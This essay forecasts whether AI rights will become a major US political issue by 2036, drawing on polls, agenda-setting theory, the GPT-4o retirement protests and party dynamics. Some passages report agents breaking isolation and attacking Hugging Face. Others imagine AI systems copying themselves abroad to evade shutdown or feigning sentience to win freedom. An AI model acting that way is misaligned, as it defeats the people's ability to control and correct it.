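A short burst of attention would not be enough for level 4, which requires an average of at least 10% over six months. In 2022, the share of Americans naming abortion as the main problem halved in roughly three months. If concern about AI rights faded at the same rate, it would have to start at about 16.5%, about twice abortion's peak of 8%, to average 10% over six months.

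The best reply is that Downs was writing about problems that most people agree are problems. Disputes between organised camps can last much longer, because each side keeps giving the other something to respond to. Guns and abortion have divided American politicians for decades without the public losing interest. Critics also say that Downs based the cycle on his impression of one issue and overlooked how related issues can draw attention to each other. AI is in the news almost every week, and some of that news could revive interest in AI rights.

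Downs himself noted that problems tend to get more attention after the cycle than before it, and governments often set up new agencies around the time public concern peaks. The cycle is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI rights will reach level 4, but a weaker reason to doubt level 3, which depends on whether the parties and their supporters are far apart.

### Why most political openings go unused

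The political scientist John Kingdon studied a different kind of attention, that of policymakers. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain the framework from his 1984 book. Kingdon described three largely separate "streams": problems competing for attention, solutions developed inside and outside government, and political conditions such as the national mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when a "policy entrepreneur" connects all three during a brief opportunity called a "policy window".

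A solution can exist before anyone has a problem for it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to a 1972 theory of organisations, which describes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Preparing solutions early matters because attention can shift to another problem before anyone has time to design a policy. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

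Supporters of AI welfare are badly prepared to use a political opening if one comes. There is no accepted measure of whether AI systems are suffering, so supporters can't point to a worsening figure, as campaigners on unemployment can. They also have few finished policies. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* says that digital minds governance, which would deal with such systems, "does not yet exist" in practice. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for the possible arrival of digital minds. Public opinion is also against AI rights, at least when pollsters ask about personhood.

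Supporters of exclusion laws had everything Kingdon's framework requires. They warned that companies would blame their software for accidents, they could copy a bill from another state, and most voters agreed with them. State legislators such as Oklahoma's Cody Maynard were the policy entrepreneurs. Yet the public hardly noticed when Tennessee passed its law.

Kingdon's framework is of limited use for predicting public salience because it explains how an issue gets onto policymakers' agenda, and policymakers can act on an issue without public controversy. The framework gives good reason to expect more quiet laws on the status of AI systems, particularly exclusion laws, but it can't rule out a public fight.

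The framework is also hard to test. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found scholars used the same terms without sharing definitions. After almost any new law, someone can say that a window must have been open. The framework is more useful as a checklist, and one item on it could change quickly, since a few lawyers could draft model AI welfare laws in a year.

### People put human problems first

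AI rights would also compete with problems that affect voters themselves. Cavari and Freedman write that most people and groups usually share the same priorities, and that these priorities change faster than opinions about how to solve the problems. People with secure, well-paid jobs might worry about the economy during a recession and turn to the environment or foreign policy in better times, while people without permanent jobs are more likely to keep putting the economy first.

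AI welfare is probably another concern that people take up when they feel secure. If so, large job losses to AI would make AI much more important to voters but make most of them less interested in its welfare.

The harms that people already blame on AI have a similar effect. The experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* pointed to widespread hostility to AI, from parents worried about chatbots to environmentalists who oppose data centres. Many groups critical of AI distrust talk of digital minds because they think it is industry hype. So some of the people who pay most attention to AI are unlikely to campaign for its rights.

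News about dangerous AI systems mostly strengthens the case for controlling them. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) describes how 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Even the few readers who may have concluded that the agents had minds of their own would have a reason to restrain them before worrying about their rights.

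But human problems sometimes introduce the subject of AI rights instead of crowding it out. New York restricted what chatbots can tell children about having emotions because legislators were worried about the children. A lawsuit over an accident can raise the question of whether an AI system could be responsible for it. And because priorities change, as Cavari and Freedman point out, the low ranking of AI rights in 2026 is weak evidence about 2036.

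Even so, this is the most robust of the doubts. Whatever happens to AI, voters in 2036 will still have bills to pay and complaints about their governments. For AI rights to reach level 4, voters would have to care about them more than about nearly all such problems.

### AI systems can't reward their supporters

Politicians usually help groups that can do something for them in return. AI systems can't vote or donate their own money to campaigns. They can't strike as workers do, because a developer could retrain or replace a system that refused to work. Their human supporters would also gain little, unlike trade union members who campaign for a pay rise, and might have to pay more for chatbots if they succeeded.

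There are also very few campaigners. *Digital minds governance* describes a field with few organisations and jobs, where a motivated newcomer could get close to the frontier within months. Most of its experts preferred building institutions quietly to running a loud public campaign, because advocacy could look like marketing for AI companies, provoke those companies into opposing them, or cause a split with AI safety researchers.

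Almost all the experts also opposed legislation on digital minds for now, and only one supported it. All 27 who discussed the exclusion bills had concerns about them, but many thought the bills would probably have little effect. A movement will probably grow slowly if the people best placed to lead it would rather avoid publicity.

Some of what supporters of AI rights want doesn't require a political movement. Dagens' *Could advanced AI ever experience consciousness?* describes a proposal from the philosopher William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola to let an AI system end a conversation if it repeatedly reports distress, which a company can do with a software update. Such measures might help AI systems, if those systems have welfare, but would also give supporters one less reason to seek legislation.

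The campaign against abortion is the best counterexample. Embryos can't vote or donate, yet the campaign to protect them has been among the most powerful in American politics. It succeeded because many people cared enough to act for beings that could give them nothing. Churches were essential because they already had members, money and places to meet.

AI rights campaigners probably can't count on traditional Christian churches for support. Two philosophers of religion interviewed for *Digital minds governance* both expected traditional Christian institutions to be sceptical of claims that AI is conscious. Some experts thought eastern religions might be more open to the idea, or that new religious movements might form with their own beliefs about AI. A new movement could be very committed, but it would take years to grow as large as the Catholic Church.

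AI companies would be richer allies, but they would probably support only a kind of personhood that limited their liability. They would have good reason to lobby for it quietly, so their support might do little to make AI rights a central issue.

### Parties may have nothing to gain from a fight

Political scientists call an issue a "valence issue" when nearly everyone wants the same result, such as less corruption. AI personhood is close to being one, given the 77% to 11% majority in Noble's poll.

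Taking the unpopular side is risky for a politician because opponents outnumber supporters by seven to one. She would break even only if supporters were seven times as likely as opponents to change their vote over the issue. If 2% of opponents abandoned her, she would lose about 1.5% of the electorate. To make up for that, she would need 14% of supporters to switch to her from other candidates.

That is possible, since members of a small movement often care more about its cause than the majority does, but testing it would be risky for a politician.

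Parties can still fight over an issue when the public agrees about it. In the 1990s, American politicians competed to be tough on crime, although both parties wanted less of it. A candidate could similarly accuse her opponent of being soft on AI personhood. She would need some evidence, such as a vote against a law denying AI personhood, and so far only a handful of legislators have cast one.

A party could also choose a more popular cause than personhood, such as a ban on cruelty to AI systems. Lopsided majorities can disappear, as the one against same-sex marriage did. One-sided opinion explains why the parties ignore AI rights now, but it isn't a strong reason to think they will still do so in 2036.

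### If AI isn't conscious

Many scholars think the moral case for AI rights fails because AI systems have no experiences, so there is no victim to protect. To conclude from this that AI rights will not soon be a central political issue, one must also assume that voters will agree and lose interest.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, is one of the most prominent sceptics. In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Seth had already argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. According to Dagens, he stresses that a brain constantly regulates itself and can't be separated from the body it controls, whereas Anthropic's AI model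 Claude is software running on hardware.

In *Once again we are told AI may be conscious*, Seth compares Claude to a computer simulation of the weather, which won't produce a real hurricane. The comparison is persuasive only if consciousness is like a hurricane in this respect. A simulated calculator really does add numbers, and philosophers who think consciousness is a kind of information processing would say it is more like adding.

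According to Nautilus, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness needs a nervous system with the large-scale rhythmic activity that shows up on an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical signals. The attack on Hugging Face didn't change his mind. He assumes the agents were still a type of language model, and he thinks such systems can do extraordinary things without having "the beginnings of an inner life".

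Recent evidence from inside an AI model hasn't settled whether AI is conscious. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told one version of Claude to count to five while it introspected. As it counted, words such as "half way" and "done" appeared in its internal layers but not in its answer. The researchers compared this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when it becomes available across the brain. Seth replied that the model still seems to lack important feedback mechanisms found in brains, and Anthropic didn't claim Claude was conscious.

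Other experts disagree with the sceptics. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, summarises Seth's argument that conscious AI is very unlikely, but acknowledges that many experts think it is coming soon or already here. Osmar (2026), in *I Believe They're Already Conscious*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is one of them, though Osmar writes for a website devoted to AI consciousness. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, calls confident claims on both sides "dubious" and suspects they are often shorthand for people's moral attitudes to AI.

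Even if the sceptics are right, we can't infer much about politics from their argument, because voters don't necessarily follow experts and many haven't made up their minds about sentient AI. The argument also doesn't apply to juristic personhood.

Sceptics may make the issue more prominent. In *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, Troy (2026) presents Seth's view that mistaking a product for a person is bad for democracy. People who share that view have a reason to oppose AI personhood publicly rather than ignore it. Troy also writes that the debate about conscious AI moved from philosophy seminars to the business pages in autumn 2026. That is still far from being a central election issue.

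### Suleyman's warning about seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks the appearance of consciousness in AI will matter sooner than actual consciousness. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) describes "seemingly conscious AI" as a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. It would speak fluently, have an empathetic personality and a long memory, make claims about its own experiences, and appear to have desires. It would also set its own goals and act on them with little supervision. In August 2025, he thought developers could build such a system with existing technology and technology that would mature within two to three years.

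In the newspaper article *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) says that companies should not build AI systems that seem conscious. He fears that these systems would make users dependent or delusional, and that some users would campaign for AI rights when they should be protecting people, animals and the environment. He calls advocacy of AI rights and citizenship "a dangerous turn" and research on AI welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous".

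He proposes that AI companies stop encouraging the idea that their products are conscious and agree on design standards, perhaps backed by law. For example, an assistant could occasionally interrupt the illusion of consciousness by reminding users of its limits. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that AI must not trigger people's empathy by claiming to suffer.

His concern about vulnerable users is reasonable, but he also runs a business that would face higher costs if AI systems had rights. He expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to create a seemingly conscious AI. If so, large companies could make such systems less common by refusing to build them, as he proposes, but they couldn't prevent them.

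Suleyman only partly supports the view that AI rights will remain obscure. He predicts that AI consciousness will become "one of the most contested and consequential debates of our generation", with a new political division between supporters and opponents of AI rights. He wants to stop AI from seeming conscious because he expects a political fight if it does.

### Whether AI rights should matter is a separate question

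Suleyman's position shows why we need to distinguish predicting that AI rights won't be a central issue from arguing that they shouldn't be. Several scholars have argued the latter. According to Caviola and Saad's summary, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that more tangible problems with AI should take priority, and Joanna Bryson and her co-authors worried in 2017 that moral consideration for AI systems would come at the expense of human interests. Carissa Véliz raises a related concern that such consideration could let people avoid responsibility for harm done by algorithms.

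MacAskill and Caviola take a different view of priorities, arguing that because there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, governments that wait for certainty may be unprepared. Someone could agree with them and still predict that voters won't care. A reader who sides with Birhane and van Dijk could also expect politicians to spend years arguing about robots, because the public often pays attention to things that scholars consider unimportant.

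The claim that AI rights shouldn't be a priority supports the prediction only if it influences people who control attention, or if voters already agree. Scholars have some influence over research funding and perhaps over which experts journalists call, but little over elections. Voters do seem to put human problems first, which supports the prediction independently of what Birhane, van Dijk and Bryson have written.

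Publicly arguing that AI rights should be a low priority can also draw attention to them, because a dispute becomes more prominent when more people join it, including those who think it is a waste of time. If Bryson's concern about human interests became a campaign slogan, AI rights would be a more prominent issue even if every voter agreed with her.

### Which doubts would survive changes in AI?

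The table ranks the doubts by how much they reduce the chance that AI rights will reach level 3 or 4 by 2036. The entry on limited attention covers both Downs and Kingdon. The ranking is a judgement, and someone interested only in level 4 could reasonably put limited attention first.

| Rank | Reason for doubt | Strength | Would it fail if AI systems changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human problems come first | Strong against level 4, moderate against level 3 | No, and job losses caused by AI would strengthen it |
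| 2 | AI systems can't reward politicians | Moderate against both | Yes, if they controlled money or won over many committed users |
| 3 | Attention is limited | Strong against level 4, weak against level 3 | Mostly not, though a steady supply of incidents would slow the decline |
| 4 | Opinion is one-sided | Moderate now, weaker by 2036 | Possibly, if more convincing systems divided the public |
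| 5 | AI isn't conscious | Weak against both | Partly, depending on which sceptic is right |

Some sceptics would still doubt that AI could be conscious even if chatbots improved. Engineers might add the feedback mechanisms that Seth says are missing from Claude, or build a system with the rhythmic activity that Godfrey-Smith considers necessary, but neither change would persuade someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious. That person would treat AI consciousness as an open question only if developers built AI from something like living tissue.

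Three of the five doubts are linked, because each depends partly on most people not believing that AI systems have minds. If a new kind of system convinced half the public that it could suffer, scepticism about consciousness would lose much of its political force, opinion would become less one-sided, and many more people might be willing to campaign. The other two doubts, limited public attention and the priority of human problems, would remain, and both are better reasons to rule out level 4 than level 3.

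## What could bring the question to the centre of politics sooner?

Users' attachment to chatbots, chatbots' claims about their own feelings, and campaigns against AI personhood could each make AI rights a recurring national controversy by 2036. Reaching level 3 would probably also take a bill with substantial financial backing and political parties on opposite sides of it. The largest user revolt so far, over OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed, and its leaders asked for very little on the model's behalf.

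### Why Caviola expects a lasting split

*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (Caviola, 2026) predicts a period of "confusion, uncertainty, and deep disagreement" over whether AI systems are conscious and deserve rights. Experts and the public already disagree about this, and Caviola gives three reasons why they are unlikely to converge.

One premise is that consciousness is hard to define and measure. An earlier abstract of *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* went further, calling it "impossible to measure directly". A chatbot's own reports can't settle the question because it can imitate human descriptions of experience whether or not it is conscious (the gaming problem), so neither side has to concede. In his 2025 article on how society will respond to AI, Caviola adds that theories of consciousness are multiplying rather than converging. This premise is solid, but by itself it gives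 reason to expect doubt rather than two hostile camps.

When evidence can't settle whether AI systems have feelings, people have more room to believe what suits them, and conflicting incentives could divide them into opposing camps. A company that profits from AI labour has a reason to deny that its systems feel anything, while someone in love with a chatbot has a reason to believe that it does.

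Caviola's remaining premise is that an AI system's behaviour can be a poor guide to its inner workings. Most people judge by a face, a voice or apparent independence, whereas experts are more likely to examine how the system processes information. A charming companion could therefore convince its users even if experts found none of the structures that some theories require. A faceless program that sorts invoices could have those structures without anyone outside the field noticing.

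The evidence for this premise is mixed. In Caviola and Ladak's experiment, neither perfectly human behaviour nor expert opinion convinced participants that Emma had feelings.

If the premises hold, disagreement should last a long time, but other outcomes are possible. Caviola's 2025 article described three scenarios: lasting disagreement, lasting scepticism and gradual acceptance. Current polls fit lasting scepticism at least as well as lasting disagreement, because few voters want rights for AI.

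Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that he expects some users to bond with AI companions and assistants, become convinced that these systems are sentient and conclude that they should have rights. He expects other people to think this is nonsense, and warns of "very significant social ruptures" when the two groups come into conflict. Undark's opinion piece *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) predicts that even the appearance of consciousness will split the public along ideological lines.

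### Disagreement isn't enough

Disagreement about whether AI systems are sentient does not necessarily make the question a political issue. Caviola acknowledges this, giving the example of people who believe that AI systems are sentient, and perhaps have more of them as friends, but don't consider the issue important when they vote.

Disagreement about whether chatbots have feelings becomes political when some people want the law to restrain others. Until then, people can disagree for years, because each can treat their own chatbot as they like. Even once people want legal restraints, the number on each side matters. If Birch's convinced users made up 2% of the electorate and cared about little else, they could cause trouble for politicians in close races, but the parties wouldn't need to organise around them.

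People who disagree about consciousness may still agree about policy. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that public deliberation could help a society discover or build an "overlapping consensus". For example, someone who thinks chatbots can suffer and someone who thinks they only manipulate users could both support a ban on chatbots that beg customers not to leave. Compromise would be much harder if a regulator wanted to shut down a system that its users considered a person.

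Caviola and Birch therefore give better reasons to expect disagreement about AI rights than to expect the issue to become politically prominent. For AI rights to become a major issue, someone would also have to make a demand that other people couldn't ignore.

### Users who lose a chatbot

The closest thing so far to a mass protest on behalf of an AI system was the campaign to save GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and many users found it warmer than its successors. The company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and it restored access within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

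A petition to keep GPT-4o had over 13,000 signatures on 2 February (PiunikaWeb, 2026) and 21,900 by mid-month (GovTech, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*). Other users started their own petitions, including *Save 4o from being deprecated by OpenAI* (2026), which asked the company to respect users' "emotional ties".

The #keep4o movement's main demands, set out in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), were that OpenAI restore access to the model, apologise for broken promises and for staff who mocked users, and publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone could run it. If OpenAI refused, supporters would cancel their subscriptions on 13 February.

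OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule. It kept the model available to outside developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But four days later it withdrew the version closest to the one ChatGPT users had known.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages but came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement and then gradually declined.

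The campaign said ChatGPT had about 800 million users, most of whom couldn't select GPT-4o. If OpenAI's 0.1% figure referred to that total, about 800,000 people were still choosing the model each day. The number of signatures on the main petition was less than 3% of that.

#### What the campaigners wanted

Most campaigners defended their own interests rather than the model's. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, Wu found that 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and fair treatment, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts. None of the main categories covered GPT-4o's welfare, though some posts about its welfare may have been sorted under "public value and social ethics".

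*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The word "who" suggests a person, but the user is claiming a right for customers, not for the model.

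The press release uses the language of personhood even less. It calls GPT-4o a "sophisticated cognitive asset" and a "public utility", and asks the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether OpenAI deceived consumers. The demand for the weights would be odd from people who thought the model was a person, since releasing them would let anyone copy or alter it.

The campaign also exaggerates Lai's findings. Lai found only that posts complaining about the lost choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights. The campaign claims that users who lose that choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, but Lai's sample can't show who joins, because every post in it already carried the campaign's hashtag.

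#### How many people could become attached?

Many more people use chatbots for emotional support than joined this campaign. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a third of British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% at least weekly and 4% daily. The same daily share in the United States would be about ten million adults. Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, which suggests the group will grow.

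But trying a chatbot for comfort takes much less commitment than campaigning for it. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities estimated in 2025 that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. That figure may already be too low, and the share would be much higher on companion apps, but it still suggests that most people use general chatbots mainly for other things.

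People's attachment to AI models could take AI rights to level 2 by 2036, because developers keep retiring models and each retirement could set off another protest. Attachment seems unlikely to take the issue to level 3. A company can satisfy most unhappy customers by selling them access to the old model, which requires no change in the law. These protests also count as disputes about AI's status only when someone asks for protection for the model's own sake.

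### What developers train chatbots to say

After a language model has learned from human writing, its developers train it further to shape its answers, including what it says about its own feelings. They write guidelines, have people or another model score the answers against them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If "I have no feelings" scores highly, most users will get that answer. Developers can use the same method to make a model claim confidently that it has feelings, or leave the question open.

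The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats Claude's consciousness as uncertain in the "constitution" it wrote for the model. Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's statements about its own consciousness as evidence, because they could come from Claude's training data.

OpenAI's published rules took a similar position in 2025, although Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, acknowledged that ChatGPT often simply answered "no". She wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying that it had an inner life, so it wouldn't, for example, give the chatbot a fear of death. By contrast, a companion app can have its characters declare their love, because its customers pay for that.

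Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI thinks Anthropic's training of Claude on its constitution is dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argues that it leads Claude to write about its "inner life", which encourages millions of users to believe it has one. He also worries that Claude could start to believe it deserves rights.

A change in how a chatbot is trained could reach far more people than any campaign. If one in 50 of ChatGPT's 800 million users asks about its feelings in a given year, OpenAI could use a single update to change the answer 16 million people get.

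People might not believe the new answer. In an experiment by Caviola and Carter Allen, participants mostly thought the chatbot was pretending when it claimed to suffer. A system trained to deny having feelings would probably be more persuasive if it began to insist that it had them. Caviola mentions a similar case, in which an AI system overrides the safeguards meant to silence it and "spooks people by seeming sentient".

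A smaller incident caused a dispute in autumn 2026. Newsbeast's *Μπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να έχει συναισθήματα;*, which draws on a BBC report, reports that an anonymous programmer built what became known as an "AI torture chamber". The programmer fed AI models mathematical patterns associated with descriptions of physical pain, and the models responded with what looked like extreme distress. Some people on social media called it possible abuse, while others said critics were mistaking a program's output for feeling.

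A few days later, Anthropic announced that it planned to let Claude end conversations with users who repeatedly abused it. The company also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to PJ Media's *Anthropic Tells Users Not to Act in an 'Abusive or Cruel' Manner* (2026).

On 1 November, Suleyman wrote that he was surprised by how many people on X thought "we should take AI rights seriously". People who reply to him on X aren't typical voters, but national media can now follow a dispute between prominent companies. Chatbots' statements about themselves are therefore the most likely route to level 2 in the next few years. The dispute would go further only if politicians disagreed about what the law should do.

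### Who would lose if AI systems could own property?

Caviola's earlier post *AI rights will divide us* says that companies could gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers and would lose that value if the systems owned themselves.

An accounting firm might spend $10,000 a year running AI agents and charge clients $100,000 for the agents' work. If the agents had a right to their earnings, the firm could lose most of the $90,000 difference. A right to refuse work would leave the earnings with the firm but make them less secure, because the agents could stop during tax season. Clients would probably pay more in either case.

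The effects could spread beyond AI companies. An agent that needs no food or housing could save nearly everything it earned, and voters might object if such agents bought farmland or apartments. But some human workers would benefit if AI labour became more expensive, so a trade union might support a rule requiring employers to pay AI systems, even if none of its members thought the systems had feelings.

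Some companies might want their systems to have a special status. In *AI Consciousness Could Become A Regulatory Moat*, Earle (2026) argues from a free-market position that such a status could lead to licensing, audits and limits on testing, which large developers could afford more easily than new competitors.

Earle's evidence of a campaign for such a status is a New York Times report that Anthropic spent months meeting religious scholars to persuade them that its models "think and feel". His warning about regulation is plausible, but the meetings don't show that Anthropic wants to keep out competitors. Anthropic would also be among the first companies to bear the cost of any new protections.

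A business campaign for AI property rights could take the issue to level 3 by 2036, because such rights would create human winners and losers. Level 4 is much less likely. If AI agents were taking people's jobs and buying their homes, most voters would probably tell Gallup that the main problem was unemployment or the cost of housing.

### Safety advocates and the off-switch

People worried about dangerous AI have their own reasons to oppose AI rights. Some argue that if a system had a right to continued existence, it would be harder to require an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists Suleyman, Max Tegmark, Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who have recently raised this concern.

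Alexander and Simon reply that rights are rarely absolute. American courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety, and can require a fair procedure before the state takes a right away. Under these principles, a government could suspend an AI system in almost any case relevant to safety, as long as it saved the system's weights and current state so that someone could restart it. Permanently deleting the system would be harder to justify.

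This is a good answer to the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but it gives less reason to think the switch would work. A system with its own money might rent computers in another country and copy itself there before anyone suspended it. Hoel and Aguirre, who think granting personhood to frontier AI would be "disastrous", also list loss of control among the consequences.

Safety advocates could also clash with believers in AI consciousness over how AI systems are trained. Caviola notes that some people might see efforts to align an AI system's values with human ones as "brainwashing". He also warns that a dangerous system could persuade people that it was sentient in order to gain more freedom.

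But AI welfare supporters and safety advocates could agree that nobody should build conscious systems. Suleyman wrote in November that if consciousness began to emerge during training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could build it without consciousness.

Safety groups, which put $19 million behind Alex Bores, can bring money and experienced campaigners to the issue. Their involvement could raise it to level 2 even without a popular movement for AI rights. It might then reach level 3 if people died because a company or court, concerned for an AI system's interests, hesitated to shut it down.

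### Can opponents make it an issue by themselves?

Politicians have campaigned before against things almost nobody was demanding. In November 2010, about 70% of Oklahoma's voters approved a constitutional amendment forbidding state courts to consider Islamic law, although nobody was seriously proposing that the courts adopt it. National politicians took up the cause and many other states considered similar measures, but the issue never became one of the country's main political divisions. Its prominence also depended partly on opponents of the amendment, which a federal court blocked after a Muslim resident of Oklahoma sued.

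Anthropic is a convenient target for opponents of AI personhood. Its ban on cruelty to Claude is a term of use and gives Claude no legal rights. PJ Media, a conservative site, nevertheless told readers that the company was trying to persuade the public that an AI model is conscious and deserves "human rights". Its article also cites Daniel McCarthy, who argued in The New York Sun that Anthropic's policy was an attack on human dignity.

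In *From AI to "Super Intelligence"*, published in the hard-right magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) asked whether machine rights would be next after the White House began replacing the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". A usage policy or a new official term was enough to prompt these writers to respond, even without a large AI rights movement.

A campaign against AI personhood could therefore reach level 2 without a strong campaign for it, especially if a presidential candidate joined in. It would struggle to reach level 3 unless a company, a court or the other party defended some form of AI status.

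### How the parties might divide

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a future in which AI welfare is a "culture war" issue. It suggests that technology enthusiasts, progressives and people attached to AI systems might support AI rights. Others would insist that AI is a tool, and a third camp would agree that the systems are conscious but want to ban them.

By 2026, an alliance between progressives and technology enthusiasts looked less likely. Many people on the left see AI companies as powerful corporations that threaten jobs and build unwanted data centres. A Democrat could oppose AI personhood by comparing it to *Citizens United*, or argue that Congress should protect workers before software. Young voters and animal advocates might move the party towards supporting AI personhood, but they would have to persuade colleagues who suspect that AI welfare is corporate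 publicity.

Republicans have a different internal conflict. Many religious conservatives reject AI personhood on principle, and they can quote Pope Leo XIV, who wrote that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain". Some business interests may want AI agents that can own property and run companies, as Javier Milei proposes. Free-market thinkers won't necessarily agree, as Earle shows. A libertarian could support machine-run companies as a matter of freedom or oppose them as a privilege granted by the state.

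Both parties will most likely continue to oppose AI personhood and argue mainly about liability. A bill to legalise AI-run companies is more likely to divide them along party lines. Business groups could persuade Republican leaders to support it, and Democrats could draw on years of campaigning against corporate power to oppose it. The main obstacle to such a split would be religious conservatives, who might force Republicans to drop the bill.

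A bill against cruelty to AI could also divide the parties, with Democrats presenting it as a limit on technology companies and Republicans ridiculing it. But some conservatives might accept the idea behind it. The PJ Media article that attacked Anthropic also discussed Immanuel Kant's view that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it dulls their compassion for one another. A voter who doesn't think chatbots feel anything could still apply the same reasoning to them.

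Party leaders could speed up the division. If a president endorsed AI-run companies, some voters who had never thought about the issue would choose a side based on who supported it. That could produce level 3 by 2036, even if most people still ranked the issue far below prices.

### Early signs

Each of these pressures should produce visible signs before AI rights become a major issue. Some events are easy to mistake for those signs.

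| Pressure | Early sign | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Users ask legislators to protect a retired model for its own sake | A petition to bring back a product |
| AI systems speaking for themselves | A leading developer lets its main chatbot claim feelings by default | A viral screenshot of one strange conversation |
| Money | A business lobby backs a bill to let AI agents own property | A company gives an agent access to its own bank account |
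| Safety | A developer or judge delays a shutdown because of the system's interests | A general warning about superintelligence |
| Organised opposition | A presidential campaign pays for advertisements against AI personhood | Another near-unanimous vote in a state legislature |
| Party division | Most Democrats and most Republicans vote on opposite sides in several states | A gap between the parties over AI regulation in general |

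The property bill would be the most informative sign. Petitions and strange conversations take little effort and will probably keep appearing whether or not AI rights become a major issue. A business lobby would spend money on a bill only if its members expected to gain from it, and the people who expected to lose would then have a reason to organise. Observers could also spot such a bill early, because state legislatures publish their bills and most states require lobbyists to register.
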